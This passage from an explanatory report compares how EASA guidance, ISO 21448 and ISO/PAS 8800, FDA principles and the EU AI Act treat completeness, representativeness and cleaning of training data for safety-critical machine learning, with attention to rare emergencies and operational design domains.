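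The paper's advice on missing values is weaker. Using the example of radar positions missing from an aircraft's path, it says developers can delete the row or fill the gap, generally with the dataset's mean. The mean position of all the aircraft in a dataset could be many kilometres from the path. An estimate from the aircraft's own earlier positions would be safer, for the reasons given in the discussion of the cleaning pipeline.

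EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the component has to work. These conditions might include altitude, time of day and image brightness. Developers can check whether the data is complete by dividing this domain into cells and counting the records in each. The data should also be representative, with each situation appearing at the right frequency.

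These two aims can conflict. Suppose one moment in 1,000 is an emergency, and engineers want examples in 49 combinations of weather and time of day. A representative sample of 100,000 independent moments contains about 100 emergencies. Even if all 49 combinations are equally likely, about six of them will have no emergencies. Real emergencies cluster in certain conditions, so more combinations would probably have none.

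Another of EASA's completeness checks compresses the data to two or three dimensions and plots it. The points should fill the plot evenly, and developers can thin out dense clusters or add examples where points are sparse. Natural traffic data would fail this check because ordinary driving forms a dense cluster, but thinning that cluster makes the data less representative. EASA wants the training, validation and test sets to be both complete and representative. Developers could reconcile these goals by testing on two sets, one with the natural mix of traffic and one with enough emergencies of each kind.

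The concept paper is guidance, and the binding rules are still in preparation. On 10 November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The regulatory team at CAE, a flight-training company, describes the proposed requirements as "high-level, technology-independent" in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, so they are unlikely to specify how many rare cases a training set must contain.

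In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Comments closed on 12 August. For a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". The question is useful for rare events, but EASA offered it as a starting point for discussion and did not define an acceptable answer.

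The industry's own standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and the US-based SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, set a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. A separate report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning has a target date of 30 June 2027, according to the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

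### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. For example, a radar may work as designed and still miss a dog. Manufacturers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that can lead a working system to behave dangerously, and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then try to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. Under the standard, manufacturers set and justify their own targets for acceptable risk.

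A filter that deletes unusual drives may remove the records that would have alerted engineers to a hazard.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds a framework for AI in mass-produced vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard. According to ISO's summary, its subjects include "data quality and completeness" and the evidence for arguing that the whole system is safe.

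UL Solutions, a safety-testing company, explains how the specification treats missing data. Suppose the training set contains no images of a certain animal because nobody specified that it should. If the animal appears on the road, its presence is the triggering condition, and the dangerous behaviour results from an insufficient specification. Engineers would have to correct the specification as well as add images of the animal. By the same reasoning, if a cleaning rule deletes rare animals, they would have to correct the rule as well as restore the lost records, since the rule would otherwise delete such records again.

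Some companies have begun to turn the framework into procedures. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how Qualcomm's engineers apply safety analysis to the dataset, from collection and labelling to maintenance. They look for hazards that insufficient data could cause and use these to set safety requirements for the dataset.

### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

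In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with its Canadian and British counterparts, published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that the relevant characteristics of the intended patients should be "sufficiently represented in a sample of adequate size", but the principles don't define "sufficiently" or "adequate". In a January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asked manufacturers to describe how they collected and processed their data. Both documents are recommendations, as FDA guidance generally is.

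Whether an exclusion is acceptable depends on which patients the policy is intended for. If a sepsis policy is for everyone who arrives in intensive care, a dataset without patients who died within 24 hours does not represent that group. If the manufacturer limits the policy to patients who have survived the first 24 hours, the same dataset may be suitable, but doctors need to know about the limit.

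Article 10 of the EU AI Act legally requires data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The Act's annex on technical documentation requires developers to describe their data cleaning methods where relevant, and gives outlier detection as an example.

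These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act.

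Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but EU authorities must take it into account when they write rules for those sectors. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to that part of the Act.

### Reasons, rare conditions and numbers

The table compares the documents that deal most directly with preparing data.

| Document | Record of cleaning | Rare conditions | Minimum number |
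|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Log of decisions, with reasons for gaps | Difficult conditions in the verification data | None |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Documented and reproducible operations | Edge and corner cases | None |
| FDA principles and draft guidance | Description of data processing | Testing in clinically relevant conditions | None |
| EU AI Act | Description of cleaning methods | Gaps that prevent compliance | None |

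None of the four requires a separate reason for every deleted record. AMLAS comes closest because developers have to explain their decisions, but one explanation could cover a rule that deletes thousands of records. Under EASA's guidance, developers should be able to trace each dataset to its source and repeat each operation. An inspector could then recover the deleted stops and check them against the footage, even if nobody had recorded the reason for each deletion.

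AMLAS is also the clearest about evidence on rare conditions, since it calls for a dataset intended to make the model fail. EASA suggests supplementing real test data with artificial data where appropriate, for example at or beyond an aircraft's safe flight limits.

The numbers in these documents are either examples or targets that developers set themselves. AMLAS, for instance, suggests that a requirement might be to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, but it does not impose that level. A universal minimum number of emergency examples would be hard to justify, because a policy learns less from a hundred stops behind the same lorry than from ten stops for different reasons. But having no minimum gives developers a lot of freedom, and much then depends on how carefully they define the conditions of use.

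### Can anyone test "sufficiently representative"?

Testing whether data is "sufficiently representative" requires knowing what it should represent and how closely. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, object that the AI Act gives only broad guidelines, and that no detailed scheme for assessing compliance existed because the supporting standards were still unfinished. They draw on audits by TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company that has developed its own catalogue of criteria since 2019.

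They require the conditions of use to be defined first, with a precise statistical definition of the application domain. They also require minimum performance levels based on risk and a test on independent samples from that domain. Article 10 of the Act similarly requires data to reflect the setting in which the system will operate.

A definition of this kind makes some claims testable. Suppose a company states that its cars will do 20 per cent of their driving at night. A random sample of 1,000 moments from that driving should contain about 200 at night, with a standard deviation of about 13. If the training data has only 150 in 1,000, it is almost four standard deviations short, and the company has to correct the mix or justify the difference.

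With a large enough sample, the same approach can expose a filter that deletes emergencies. If one moment in 1,000 should be an emergency, a sample of 1,000 could easily contain none by chance. In 10,000 independent moments, the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000, so a reviewer who found none would have good reason to suspect the cleaning rule.

EASA calls getting reliable information about the true frequencies one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness. Drawing on MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning in aviation, it concludes that developers must assess completeness case by case, usually with extensive expert work and judgement. A list of conditions also includes only what the experts who write it think of. If none of them thinks of a mattress on the road, counting the examples in the listed cells will not show that it is missing.

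A system can fail in emergencies and still have a good average, so the definition also needs a separate category for emergencies, with its own minimum performance and enough test drives to check whether the system meets it.

Audits suggest that developers often neglect this first step. Schweighofer and colleagues list inadequate definitions of the domain among the common pitfalls they found in their audits, along with leakage between training and test data, neglected biases and failure to check for changes in the data over time.

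Other published cases are demonstrations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS, alongside the process in ISO 21448, to a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence, even for a demonstration. The British Standards Institution's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an object-detection system but does not address all of the specification's requirements. Such cases can show that developers are able to produce the evidence, but not that policies developed this way have fewer accidents.

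Developers can also make their data look more complete by narrowing the conditions of use. EASA allows them to choose a smaller range for the learned component than for the whole system, so a company with no records of snow could exclude snow from the component's domain. This is legitimate if the car can recognise snow and stop driving itself in time, so EASA asks for requirements on monitoring the domain and detecting unfamiliar inputs. A company can choose not to run its cars when it snows, but any car it runs on city streets will encounter children, so it cannot exclude them from the domain.
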